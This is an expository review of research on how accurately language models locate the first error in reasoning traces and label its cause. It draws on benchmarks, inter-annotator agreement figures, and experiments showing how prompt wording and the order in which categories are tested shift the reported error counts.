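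Current models would probably do better still, but ProcessBench may no longer be a good way to measure this. Wang, Singh and colleagues left it out of their 2026 tests because its solutions are short and its problems have been public for years. A model might rely on a correct solution from its training data instead of checking the one it was given.

Reasoning models also produce much longer traces, which are harder to check. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a benchmark built from 1,236 such traces in maths, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens (pieces of words), compared with about 760 for ProcessBench's olympiad solutions. They have too many small steps to mark one by one, so the researchers divided each trace into sections, 16 on average, and had people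 with advanced degrees mark those. The model has to find every wrong section, not only the first.

GPT-4-turbo had the best score in DeltaBench's original tests, an F1 of 40.8 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 30.9 and o1-mini 19.9. On ProcessBench, o1-mini had been far ahead of GPT-4o, so a good result on short solutions is weak evidence of a good result on long ones. Scores fell as the traces lengthened from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000. They also varied with the kind of mistake: DeepSeek-V3 scored 36 on calculation errors but 23 on strategy errors, where the model chooses a bad approach. Models were worse at criticising their own traces than those of other models, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own.

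More recent models have scored only slightly higher. In the tests by Wang, Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 47.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.4. Both models came out in 2026 and already have successors. The researchers attribute part of the gain over GPT-4-turbo to their use of a different prompt and different rules for handling errors that carry through to later steps.

Some of the difficulty probably lies in DeltaBench's labels, since it would be surprising if models had improved so much at mathematics and so little at checking it. DeltaBench counts a section as an error if the annotators marked it wrong or unhelpful. But a section that explores a dead end may contain no false statement, and the prompt in the 2026 tests told models not to treat a different valid approach as a flaw. Wang, Singh and colleagues used the same prompt and measure on DeltaBench and on the olympiad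 solutions of Hard2Verify. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 on Hard2Verify and 61.8 on DeltaBench, where random guessing could score up to 50. Finished solutions seem to be much easier to check than long, exploratory ones.

GPT-5.4 also flagged far too many sections. Annotators had marked only about one in six of the DeltaBench sections it flagged. Part of the reason is probably that the researchers' method carries a flagged fault forward into later sections, but the result still suggests that GPT-5.4's flags are a poor way to count errors in long traces.

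The first error may also not be well defined. Samanta and colleagues had three strong models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, independently name the first wrong step in traces already divided into numbered steps. All three chose the same step in 51% of the traces and were within one step of each other in 74%. A one-step difference may not matter if both steps belong to the same calculation, but it matters a lot if one step is an interpretation of the question and the next is arithmetic, because the cause label will change.

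The same study found that models reading their own unstructured reasoning tend to place the error too late. This tendency may be real, but the study's method exaggerates it. The researchers had no human labels, so they used the three strong models' answers as the reference. When these disagreed, they took the earliest step that any of the models had named, so one premature guess was enough to make a correct answer look late.

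In records of AI agents' work, finding the first error is also harder than judging each step. The best model in *AgentProcessBench* (2026) judged 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in 65.8% of cases.

### Where an error enters and where it shows

The kind of mistake affects where models locate it. Srivatsa and colleagues compared the true position of each error in the grade-school set with the position the models gave. The models tended to place misunderstandings of the question well after the true step, and missing or extra quantities slightly before it. Calculation and unit-conversion errors showed no such shift.

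This pattern makes sense because a reader can check a multiplication without looking at anything else, while a misreading often produces a reasonable sentence whose error only becomes visible later. If diagnosing models place misreadings too late, they probably label some of them as other kinds of error, which would make published counts of misreadings too low. Srivatsa and colleagues tested only the locations, so the size of that effect is unknown.

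Suppose a shop has 200 books. It sells half of them on Monday and 60% of the remainder on Tuesday. How many are left? After Monday there are 100, Tuesday's sales are 60, and the answer is 40. The subject model writes:

1. Half of 200 is 100, so 100 books remain after Monday.
2. On Tuesday the shop sells 60% of 200, which is 120.
3. 100 − 120 = −20, so −20 books are left.

The first error is in step 2, where the weaker model takes 60% of the original stock instead of the remaining stock. Step 2 looks plausible, and 60% of 200 is 120, so a diagnosing model that checks the trace step by step may accept it and flag only step 3, because a shop can't have −20 books. It might then call the failure a calculation error, although the subtraction is correct.

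Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, developed a method called PRO to deal with this gap. It needs no extra training and works with any capable model. PRO checks each step in two directions:

- The incoming check asks whether the problem and the steps accepted so far support this step.
- The outgoing check asks whether this step is a sound basis for the next one.

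PRO rejects a step that fails the incoming check and accepts one that passes both the incoming and outgoing checks. A step that passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one is interesting because a checker that only works forwards would have accepted it.

In the bookshop trace, step 2 could be such a case. It passes the incoming check because it looks reasonable, but it fails the outgoing check because the next step has to take 120 books from the remaining 100. That failure shows only that steps 2 and 3 don't fit together, not that step 2 is wrong. PRO therefore splits the two steps into smaller ones and checks again, which might separate "Tuesday's sales are 60% of the stock" from "the stock is 200".

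If the conflict remains, PRO lists up to five steps that might be the source. It rewrites each one and checks whether the new version is consistent with the steps next to it. Changing step 2 to "60% of 100, which is 60" removes the conflict, because 100 − 60 = 40. Step 3 can't be repaired in a similar way, because 100 − 120 does equal −20. A final comparison of the candidates should therefore select step 2. This method is weaker than a repair test, because the subject model never continues from the corrected step.

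Wang, Yang and colleagues also prove two results about the checks. A forward-only checker flags the first step that fails the incoming check, while a two-way checker flags the first step that fails either the incoming or the outgoing check. The first result is that the two-way checker never flags a step later than the forward-only checker does, and sometimes flags one earlier. The second is that two traces can have identical incoming results but different outgoing ones, so no rule that uses only the incoming results can always identify the step a two-way checker should flag.

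Both proofs are correct, but they don't show that a check that flags an error earlier flags the right step. A strict outgoing check might fail step 1 of the bookshop trace, which is correct, because step 2 ignores the 100 books that step 1 leaves. The proofs also don't show that forward checking must miss the source of the error. The first error is by definition wrong given the problem and the steps before it, so a perfect forward checker would reject step 2 as soon as it compared that step with the question. Real checkers fall short of this because they accept steps that merely sound right. Better models should narrow the gap, and how much PRO adds has to be measured by experiment.

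On the 400 grade-school solutions in ProcessBench, PRO does little better than GoV, a forward-only method. Across four models, PRO found the first error 0 to 6 percentage points more often. Qwen2.5-72B gained the most, but with PRO it also wrongly rejected more sound solutions.

The medical test used 225 sound traces and 225 copies with a planted error. PRO found the first error 8 to 15 percentage points more often than GoV, but it also rejected more of the sound traces with every model, by 2 to 11 points. Part of the gain may therefore come from flagging errors more readily. With DeepSeek-V3.2, PRO located 42.2% of the errors, compared with 33.8% for GoV, so it still missed or misplaced more than half. It correctly passed 48.9% of the sound traces, compared with 59.1% for GoV.

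The clearest support for the idea comes from an arithmetic task with reasoning chains of adjustable length. With Llama-3.3-70B, GoV scored 99.4% on the shortest problems and PRO scored 98.4%, but on the longest, PRO scored 56.5% and GoV 46.6%. We would expect this pattern if PRO helps when an error can carry through more steps before it shows.

One of the medical cases shows how far apart the two points can be. The question is what is damaging the cells in the pancreas of a ten-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes. The planted error is an unsupported claim about the cause at step 2. Steps 3 and 4 give sensible facts about the immune system. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is absurd because beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug that makes patients pass more urine. GoV flagged step 5 and PRO flagged step 2. The researchers count only PRO as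 correct, but the mistake about furosemide doesn't obviously follow from the one at step 2, and a human reader might reasonably call it a second error.

Later steps can also show that a step that looks wrong is not an error. Reasoning models often try an approach, notice a problem and change course. A checker that sees only the trace so far may treat the detour as the first error. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues trained a small checking model that also reads the later steps. It put the first error in the wrong place in 15.7% of cases with the later steps and 37.6% without them. They attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer penalising detours. Some of the difference may arise because they trained the model with the later steps, so it would do badly without them anyway. Still, the finding supports giving a diagnosing model the whole trace, as most researchers already do.

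None of this helps if the error never produces a visible problem. If the bookshop problem is changed so that the shop sells 40% of the remainder on Tuesday, the right answer becomes 60. A subject model that again takes the percentage of 200 gets 80 sales and 20 books left. Every number is plausible and every step leads smoothly to the next, so the outgoing check finds nothing wrong. A reference answer of 60 would show that 20 is wrong, but not which step caused the error. To find the error, the diagnosing model has to compare step 2 with the wording of the question or with a worked solution.

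A checker's own mistakes can spread through a trace in the same way. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that checks statements in a trace against outside sources, then flags the steps that depend on any false ones. One trace correctly stated that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is the difference between two triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on). For example, 3 + 4 + 5 is 15 − 3. The tool found a similar but different claim, concluded that the statement was false, and flagged 18 steps in a row. Anyone counting flagged steps would have recorded 18 errors from this one false alarm.

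## How accurate are the cause labels?

A diagnosing model has to find the step where the mistake occurs and also correctly identify the type of mistake. Researchers mainly test the second ability by planting a known type of error in a correct solution and checking whether the model names it, or by having people label real failures and comparing their labels with the model's.

When someone plants an error in a correct solution, they know which label is right. For example, if they change 70 kg to 77 kg in the dosage problem to plant a unit conversion error, the right label is "unit conversion error". But this test covers only mistakes that somebody thought of, and the intended label is wrong if the error was planted incorrectly. Human labels cover the mistakes that subject models really make, but matching them mostly shows agreement rather than accuracy, because careful readers can differ.

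### The early tests with planted errors

In the 2024 test by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly identified the type of planted error only about half the time on both sets of maths problems. Errors in the answer key don't explain the low score, since three people checked 180 of the 1,800 flawed solutions GPT-4 had written and found that 92.5% met the requirements.

The paper also breaks down the labels that GPT-3.5 gave to each type of planted error in the grade-school problems. The percentages below come from those counts, which pool several versions of the prompt:

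| Planted error | Named correctly | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | 73% | Calculation (13%) |
| Hallucination (an invented, unrelated statement) | 70% | Context value (14%) |
| Calculation | 53% | Contradictory step (14%) |
| Counting | 40% | Calculation (21%) |
| Formula confusion | 34% | Calculation (21%) |
| Contradictory step | 21% | Calculation (35%) |
| Context value (doesn't match the question) | 20% | Calculation (30%) |
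| Operator (such as + for ×) | 8% | Calculation (37%) |
| Missing step | 1% | Calculation (38%) |

GPT-3.5 used "calculation error" as a catch-all. It gave 890 solutions that label, but only 119 of them (13%) contained a planted calculation error. Calculation errors made up 7% of the solutions it labelled but 26% of its labels, so a chart of the labels would have made them look about four times as common as they were.

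GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the example shows why a large sample doesn't make up for bad labels. Labeling mistakes don't cancel out if most of them go in the same direction.

Overlapping definitions were part of the problem. The list defines a calculation error as one that "appears during the calculation process" and an operator error as a single wrongly applied operator. A solution that divides where it should multiply fits both definitions.

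Missing steps are hard to label for a different reason. There is no wrong line to point at, so a reader has to notice that something is absent, and may mistake the next line for bad arithmetic. Six models averaged 2.9% accuracy on this type, and accuracy stayed low when the researchers moved "missing step" to the top of the list of error types.

Newer models are much better at detecting planted errors, including omissions, though the best models far outperform the rest. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) used a program, rather than a model, to plant errors in medical-physics worksheets, such as calculations of radiation dose. Google's Gemini 4 Argon located the error in all 150 flawed worksheets and raised one false alarm on 150 sound ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol located 148 with no false alarms.

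Nusrat then tested 20 worksheets that each left out a correction for distance from the radiation source. Three leading models detected the omission every time, while three weaker ones accepted 16 to 18 of the 20 worksheets. GPT-6 Luna, one of the weaker models, had applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations. A model can evidently apply a correction in its own work and still fail to detect when someone else leaves it out.

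None of these models had to name the type of error, though, so the results don't measure how much models' ability to do so has improved since 2024. Most of the planted errors were also large, and so easier to notice.

### Getting the intended error

A model asked to make a specific type of error does not always produce it. In *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, Yang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5 for five wrong answers to each of 20 university-level problems, one for each type of student error: a careless slip, a gap in knowledge, a misconception, a wrong choice of method, and "structural blindness", which means failing to see how the parts of a problem fit together. GPT-5 had the correct answers and the definitions of the error types. The researchers judged that 18 of the 100 answers didn't show the requested type, including 10 of the 20 meant to show structural blindness.

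When GPT-5 did the checking instead, it reported a mismatch in only 8% of cases overall and 20% for structural blindness. Relying on that check would have left many mislabelled examples in the answer key. With 18% of the key wrong, a perfect diagnosing model would score only about 82%, and a model that misapplied the categories in the same way as GPT-5 could score higher.

In a larger test with several OpenAI models, the success rate ranged from 50% to 71%, depending on the models and the setup. Average success rates were 77% to 92% for producing slips, misconceptions and wrong methods, but the rate for knowledge gaps never exceeded 35%. This was largely because the models tended to write that they weren't sure instead of giving a definite wrong answer, which the researchers counted as a failure.

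One author judged all of these answers and knew which type each was supposed to show, so the rates are rough. Still, they are well below the 92.5% that Li and colleagues reported. A likely reason is that most of Li and colleagues' types describe the error visible in the answer, while Yang and Li's describe what the student failed to know or understand. The same wrong line can come from a slip or a misconception, so it's harder to write a line that shows only one of these causes.

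### Model-written mistakes and students' mistakes

Even a correctly planted error may not resemble a natural one. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, tested how much the source of a solution matters. They collected 224 solutions by high-school students to 14 exam problems, and had various models write another 224 solutions to the same problems in the role of a student. Experts marked both sets. Four models then graded them using a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the expert's score:

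| Grading model | Model-written solutions | Students' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% |

The marking scheme was clear enough to follow. On a sample of 50 student solutions, a second human grader gave the same score as the first 82% of the time and never differed from it by two points or more. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' solutions.

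Untidy writing doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 badly graded student solutions in a standard format, and the grades for 88.9% of them were still off by two points or more. The mistakes in the model-written solutions were more alike than the students' mistakes, though there were no fewer of them. The students' next steps were also much harder for a small language model to predict.

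These tests checked scores, not cause labels, and some of the disagreement was about how many marks to deduct for an error. In 26 of the 64 cases where Gemini's scores were furthest off, the main problem was the severity of the penalty, such as giving credit for work that followed from a calculation mistake.

The results are a clear warning against testing a tutoring system only on model-written mistakes. They are less worrying for diagnosing a subject model, because its wrong answers are model-written too. But a mistake a model makes on request may differ from one it makes while trying to answer correctly, and RealMath-Eval doesn't compare the two, so researchers need human labels for natural failures.

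### When two people read the same failures

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to label wrong attempts by three openly available models, which worked either alone or as agents with tools. The labels came from a list of 17 errors, including faulty reasoning, repeating steps without progress, and checking an answer badly. GPT-5.6 Sol had to decide whether each error appeared in an attempt and cite evidence for every "yes". An attempt could have several labels.

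Two people separately labelled a sample of 60 failed attempts with the same list. The researchers then dropped 18. Six turned out to have correct or equivalent answers, nine had an outcome that the researchers couldn't settle, and three had a faulty task or record. That left 42 attempts and 42 × 17 = 714 yes-or-no decisions:

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 86.8% | 0.472 |
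| GPT-5.6 Sol and a person, on average | 88.0% | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and the first person | 84.5% | about 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and the second person | 91.5% | about 0.69 |

The paper doesn't give the last two kappas, but its other figures imply them.

The raw agreement is high largely because most of the answers were "no". The published figures imply that the first person said "yes" about 91 times and the second about 117 times, but that both said "yes" on the same decision only 57 times. So when at least one of them saw an error, both did in only 38% of cases. Answering "no" every time would have matched the first person on 87% of the decisions, a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

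A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other just by labeling the way one of them does. Suppose ten traces each contain two mistakes, like the dosage trace, and each reader gives one label per trace. One person always labels the earliest mistake, and another always labels the most serious one. In six traces, the earliest mistake is also the most serious, so the two people agree on six of the ten. A model that always labels the most serious mistake agrees with the second person on all ten traces and with the first on six, for an average of eight, compared with six between the two people.

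But the same pattern could appear if the model were more accurate than both people. If each person occasionally made mistakes on different traces and the model made none, it would agree with each of them more often than they agreed with each other. AlphaDiana's figures are consistent with both explanations. The large difference between 84.5% and 91.5% suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol applied the categories much as the second person did, though the first person may have been less careful.

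Agreement was slightly higher between the model and a person than between the two people, but this difference shouldn't be given much weight either. The 95% confidence intervals for the two kappas overlap heavily, at 0.470–0.602 for the model and a person and 0.393–0.554 for the two people.

Zhou and colleagues don't report agreement for each of the 17 categories. Misreading the task and calculating incorrectly are optional subtypes of "reasoning error" in their list, and the human check didn't cover the subtypes. They also sensibly say that the families they group the errors into are "not root-cause attributions".

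*Learning How to Cube* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different labelling task. Two experts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each sorted 50 reasoning traces by the main strategy used. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.37, and Claude's kappas with them were 0.45 and 0.48.

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) compared the judgments of their diagnosing model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with people's on simpler questions about reasoning in six languages. They removed the final answer from each reasoning trace, translated the trace into English if necessary, and asked which answer the reasoning supported, whether it was coherent, and whether it contained enough information.

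| Question | Kappa, two people | Kappa, model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer does the reasoning support? | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Is the reasoning coherent? | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Does it contain enough information? | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The model's figures come from only 24 traces, so one changed judgement moves its raw agreement by about four percentage points. The researchers also left out cases on which the people disagreed, which probably made the comparison easier for the model. They then used Llama to sort errors into types and reported, for example, that 23% involved unsupported claims. But the agreement figures cover only the three questions in the table, so they don't measure whether the error types are right.

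Agreement on causes can be much higher or lower than in these studies. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, three experts using an ordered category list reached a multi-rater kappa of 0.912. Beesetty found a kappa of 0.093 between native speakers and a diagnosing model on one disputed category. Some studies give no agreement figure. In *Physics-R1* (2026), one person labelled 100 wrong physics answers, and the researchers left a second reading for later.

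### Settling the disagreements first

Human readers can improve the reference by discussing their disputed cases before anyone compares their labels with a model's. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, did this with 100 moments from online maths lessons in which a pupil got something wrong. Two researchers who knew the category list well disagreed on 29 cases (kappa 0.588), then spent about 90 minutes settling them without seeing any model's labels.

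Three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, agreed with each other (kappa 0.755 to 0.781) more than with the settled labels (0.524 to 0.597). Taking their majority vote didn't help, as its kappa with the settled labels was 0.568.

The models agreed with each other so well partly because they made the same mistakes. Whatever the true category was, their most common wrong label was "conceptual gap", meaning that the pupil had a wrong mathematical idea. They also used this label when there was too little evidence for any diagnosis. In one case, a pupil got two simple divisions right before the recording became unclear partway through the next step. The people declined to diagnose it, but all three models labelled it a conceptual gap. Overall, the people marked 21% of cases as impossible to diagnose, while each model marked only 9% or 10%.

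The settled labels may be wrong, and the study used conversations between pupils and tutors rather than models' written solutions. But it is good evidence that a majority vote among several models' diagnoses doesn't replace a check by people.

### Which labels hold up?

Very few studies report results for each category, so it's only possible to give a rough answer.

Models seem to label unit conversion errors most accurately, though the evidence is thin. GPT-3.5 correctly named 73% of the planted ones, but 44% of its "unit conversion" labels were on other kinds of error. Srivatsa and colleagues found that models also tend to place these errors at about the right step, but only 5% of the attempts in that dataset, or about 50, had one. None of the 2026 comparisons with people gives a separate figure for unit conversion.

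Arithmetic errors are easy to locate, but models apply the label both too often and too rarely. GPT-3.5 called many other mistakes calculation errors. The three models that Cohn and colleagues tested instead missed most "procedural slips", where the pupil has the right method but carries it out wrongly. They labelled these slips correctly only 22% of the time and called them conceptual gaps 61% of the time. These percentages come from only 18 labels, three for each of six slips.

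*MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of maths tutoring, suggests the opposite. With the simplest prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 correctly diagnosed every procedural misconception but only 46% of the conceptual ones. But all the procedural scores are multiples of one-eighth, so there were probably only eight procedural cases. I wouldn't conclude from either study that current models count too many arithmetic errors or too few. Whether they overcount or undercount probably depends on the model and on which other categories are available.

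There is hardly any direct evidence on how accurately models label misreadings of the question. The closest planted error type is the context value error, where a solution uses a value that doesn't match the question. GPT-3.5 named 20% of these correctly and called 30% calculation errors. Cohn and colleagues have a category for answering a different question or using numbers from another problem, which the models most often mistook for a conceptual gap, but there were only eight cases. These results, and models' tendency to locate misreadings too late in a solution, suggest that published counts of misreadings are too low.

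In the planted-error tests, models did worst on missing steps. Leading models can now reliably notice some omissions, but there is no comparable evidence that they label them correctly.

Labels seem to be most reliable when the error leaves an obvious sign in the text. Oladri and colleagues expected this pattern and found it when they compared two model passes over the same outputs. The passes agreed on more than 80% of cases in the categories with a clear sign, but on only 7.7% for "overcounting", where a model keeps calculating after it has reached the right answer.

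Some researchers use poor labels only for totals. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) sorted failures with fixed rules instead of a diagnosing model, and its labels matched the settled human labels in 154 of 300 cases (kappa 0.355). The researchers therefore warn against reading the labels as the true cause of any single failure, but they still use them to describe the overall pattern. That is safe only if the wrong labels roughly cancel out, which they didn't for GPT-3.5's calculation errors or for the conceptual gaps in the tutoring study. Researchers who publish totals should have people label a sample and report how often the model confused each pair of categories, since even a small table would show which totals are probably too high.

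## How far do the results depend on the prompt and the category rules?

When a model's labels differ from people's, the cause may be the model, the prompt or the rules for choosing a category. Beesetty tried to separate these explanations, using wrong answers to maths problems in eleven languages. The project began as a count of failures by type, and the same type was the most common in all twelve subject models. Most of the paper explains why that result didn't hold up.

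### One failure, twelve models

The 22 questions were grade-school word problems, machine-translated from English. Many were the same problem with different numbers, so there were only eight distinct structures. The subject models' accuracy ranged from 70.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.5% for Neural-Chat-7b, a small model. Beesetty removed 60 records in which the software had failed, leaving 2,316 graded records, including 1,546 wrong answers.

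One model, Claude Sonnet 5, diagnosed all of them. It received the translated question, the reference answer and the subject model's output. It judged whether the answer was right, then looked for three kinds of failure. For each one it had to quote evidence from the trace or write "none":

- **Compositional Collapse:** the model notices a required part of the problem, then drops or misapplies it.
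- **Reasoning Drift:** the early steps are correct, but a later step introduces an error that spreads through the rest.
- **Format Instability:** the model breaks a required output format. This applied to only two of the 22 problems.

Wrong answers with no evidence for any of these went into a fourth category, Mismodeling. A program then checked the categories in a fixed order and labeled each wrong answer with the first one that matched. It checked Collapse first, a choice Beesetty didn't think was important at the time.

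The first two definitions overlap. In the bookshop problem, suppose the subject model writes that Tuesday's sales are 60% of the remaining books and correctly finds that 100 remain, but then takes 60% of the original 200. This error fits Collapse, because the model stated a condition and then didn't apply it. It also fits Drift, because the early steps were correct and a later one made the answer wrong.

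### How the order of the tests decides the result

Just over half of the wrong answers (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and nearly all of these combined Collapse with Drift. The published percentages imply roughly this breakdown:

| Evidence recorded | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Collapse and Drift | 761 |
| Collapse only | about 410 |
| Drift only | about 230 |
| Another combination | 14 |
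| None | about 130 |

If the program tests for Collapse first, the 761 shared cases count as Collapse, which then accounts for 76.4% of failures. If it tests for Drift first, they count as Drift, and Collapse's share can fall to 26.4%. Beesetty tried all six orders that could make a difference. Collapse was the most common label in three of them and Drift in the other three.

The order also changes how the subject models compare with each other. In the table below, the figures marked "about" come from subtracting the overlap in the last column from the Collapse-first share:

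| Subject model | Collapse share, Collapse tested first | Collapse share, Drift tested first | Evidence for more than one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-Chat-7b | 90.2% | about 18% | 72.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | about 36% | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.5% | 51.6% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.0% | about 11% | 38.7% |

Neural-Chat seems much more prone to this failure than Sonnet 5 when Collapse comes first, and much less prone when Drift comes first, even though neither model has changed.

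Sonnet 5 is the only subject model whose most common label stayed the same when the two tests swapped places. It was also the diagnosing model, so it may have judged its own work differently, but the study can't show whether it did.

The overlap between categories isn't limited to very weak models. Four of the twelve models got under 10% of the problems right and produced almost half of the failures. When those four are excluded, 38.7% of the remaining failures still had evidence for more than one category.

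*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), which examines how well compressed models use tools in Polish, also labels failures by a fixed priority order. Reversing that order would change the label on 101 of the 140 failures by one model, PLLuM, so the researchers base their description of PLLuM's failures on counts that don't depend on the order.

Category rules can affect human labels too. For *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese academic questions, people gave each sampled wrong answer one of five labels. When several applied, a gap in subject knowledge took priority, followed by misunderstanding the question. These accounted for 47.7% and 39.8% of failures, and the researchers concluded that knowledge and understanding are the main bottlenecks. They may be right, but the rule favours these two categories, and the paper's description of it includes no test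 of a different order.

A safer approach is to report the percentage of failures that show any evidence of each category. In Beesetty's data, that is 76.4% for Collapse and 64.7% for Drift. These add up to more than 100%, so readers can see that the categories overlap. The percentages still depend on whether Sonnet 5 identified that evidence correctly.

### Agreement on answers, disagreement on causes

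To check the evidence, Beesetty had native speakers of all eleven languages read 179 traces, with one reader per language. The readers judged whether each answer was right and, if it was wrong, whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They saw a short definition and an example of this error, but not the category's name or Sonnet 5's verdict.

The readers and Sonnet 5 agreed 97.8% of the time on whether an answer was right, with a kappa of 0.932. In the four cases where they disagreed, part of the text was cut off, either in the reader's copy or in the subject model's output.

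The readers judged 142 answers wrong. On whether those answers showed Collapse, agreement almost disappeared:

| | Reader: yes | Reader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5: yes | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Sonnet 5: no | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142 traces, or 50.7%. Chance alone would give 45.7%, so kappa is 0.093. Uneven use of the labels doesn't explain the low kappa, because Gwet's AC1, the alternative Zec and colleagues recommend, is also low, at 0.015.

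Sonnet 5 marked Collapse in 73% of the traces where the reader saw it, but also in 62% of the traces where the reader didn't. Its label was therefore very weak evidence that a reader would see Collapse. It also marked Collapse 1.81 times as often as the readers did.

Agreement might be this poor because the category is too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or because Sonnet 5 applied it differently from people. Comparing one model with one person can't show which, so Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 traces without seeing the first labels.

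The second group marked 21 traces "Unclear". On the other 121, the two groups agreed 83.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.659. Sonnet 5's kappa was 0.074 with the first group and 0.094 with the second. Leaving out the unclear cases makes the human agreement look better, but not by enough to change the conclusion. If every "Unclear" counts as a "yes", the least favourable choice, kappa between the two groups is still 0.467.

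People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently, at least with this definition and example. Both groups saw the same example, so they may have agreed partly because it led them to the same narrow reading.

A second human label can also show that labels are much less reliable than agreement between models suggests. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy pilot study, two careful human readers had a kappa of only 0.17 when they assigned outcome labels, while two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. The researchers concluded that they needed to redesign the categories.

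Beesetty also gave the original prompt to two other models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with Sonnet 5 more than with people. On the same 121 traces, its kappa was 0.333 with Sonnet 5, compared with 0.064 and 0.090 with people. By contrast, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32b found Collapse far less often than people did. A second model would have been a poor substitute for a second person in this study.

### The same model with the human instructions

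Beesetty next gave Sonnet 5 the instructions that the human readers had received, word for word, and had it label the 142 traces again. It answered "Unclear" for 26 of them. The table compares the results wherever both sides gave a definite label:

| Comparison | Traces | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second groups of readers | 121 | 83.5% | 0.659 |
| Original prompt and first group | 121 | 50.4% | 0.074 |
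| Original prompt and second group | 121 | 52.1% | 0.094 |
| Human instructions and first group | 106 | 77.4% | 0.537 |
| Human instructions and second group | 106 | 82.1% | 0.636 |
| Original prompt and human instructions | 106 | 58.5% | 0.197 |

With the new instructions, Sonnet 5 agreed with the second group almost as well as the two groups agreed with each other. It also no longer overcounted Collapse, which it identified in 44.3% of traces, compared with 40.5% to 42.1% for people. On the same 106 traces, the original prompt gave a kappa of only 0.147 with the second group, so the improvement doesn't come from dropping the traces the model judged unclear.

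In the last row, Sonnet 5's labels under one prompt barely agreed with its labels under another, although both prompts described roughly the same failure. A paper that reported only that Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the errors would leave out the prompt, which mattered most here.

Beesetty identifies four differences between the original prompt and the human instructions:

1. The original definition covered a part of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the human version covered only parts it had noticed.
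2. The original prompt asked for evidence of every failure in every trace, which may encourage a model to find something. People answered one yes-or-no question, and only about wrong answers.
3. People saw an example of the failure, and the model didn't.
4. The original prompt told the model to judge the trace against the reference answer.

The experiment changed all four at once, so it can't show which one mattered. The original prompt also differed in at least two other ways. It included the name "compositional collapse", which the readers never saw, and it had no "Unclear" option.

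Other research makes several of these explanations plausible. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested the effect of asking for a particular error. They planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in explanations of moral judgements about images, then gave a diagnosing model three different prompts:

| Prompt | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Invented details found | False alarms on sound explanations |
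|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks if there is any error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Defines all three errors | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Also directs the model to look for omissions | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Defining the errors helped a great deal and did not add false alarms. Telling the model to look for omissions helped it find a few more, but also made it flag half of the sound explanations. Park and colleagues suggest that the model overapplied the category it had been told to look for. The same could also have happened with Beesetty's original prompt, although that prompt asked about three failures rather than stressing one.

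A low score on a test with planted errors may reflect the prompt as much as the model. The share of omissions detected rose from 31% to 90% without any change to the explanations.

Worked examples and category names may also affect the results. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions of categories and had small models label political texts. For example, the prompt might give the definition of a march under the label "rally". On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B followed the swapped definition 10.75% of the time and kept to the original label 55.80% of the time. The models seemed to rely more on their existing associations with a label than on the definition in the prompt. However, changing the labels on worked examples did redirect their answers.

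After Mishra and colleagues trained two small models on human labels, the models stuck to the original labels even more closely than before and followed the definitions little or no better. A developer who trains a diagnosing model on human labels and later revises the category list may therefore need to relabel the training data.

Sonnet 5 is much more capable than these models, so it may follow definitions better. Changing one feature of Beesetty's prompt at a time would be a more direct test, and it would take few model calls because there are only 142 traces.

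### The missing spots

Part of the disagreement had a different cause. Beesetty split the results by language and found that Sonnet 5 diagnosed Collapse far more often than the readers did in Telugu, Swahili and Bengali, but that there was no overall gap across the other eight languages. Bengali and Telugu appeared in only one round of testing, which used two versions of a single problem about puppies.

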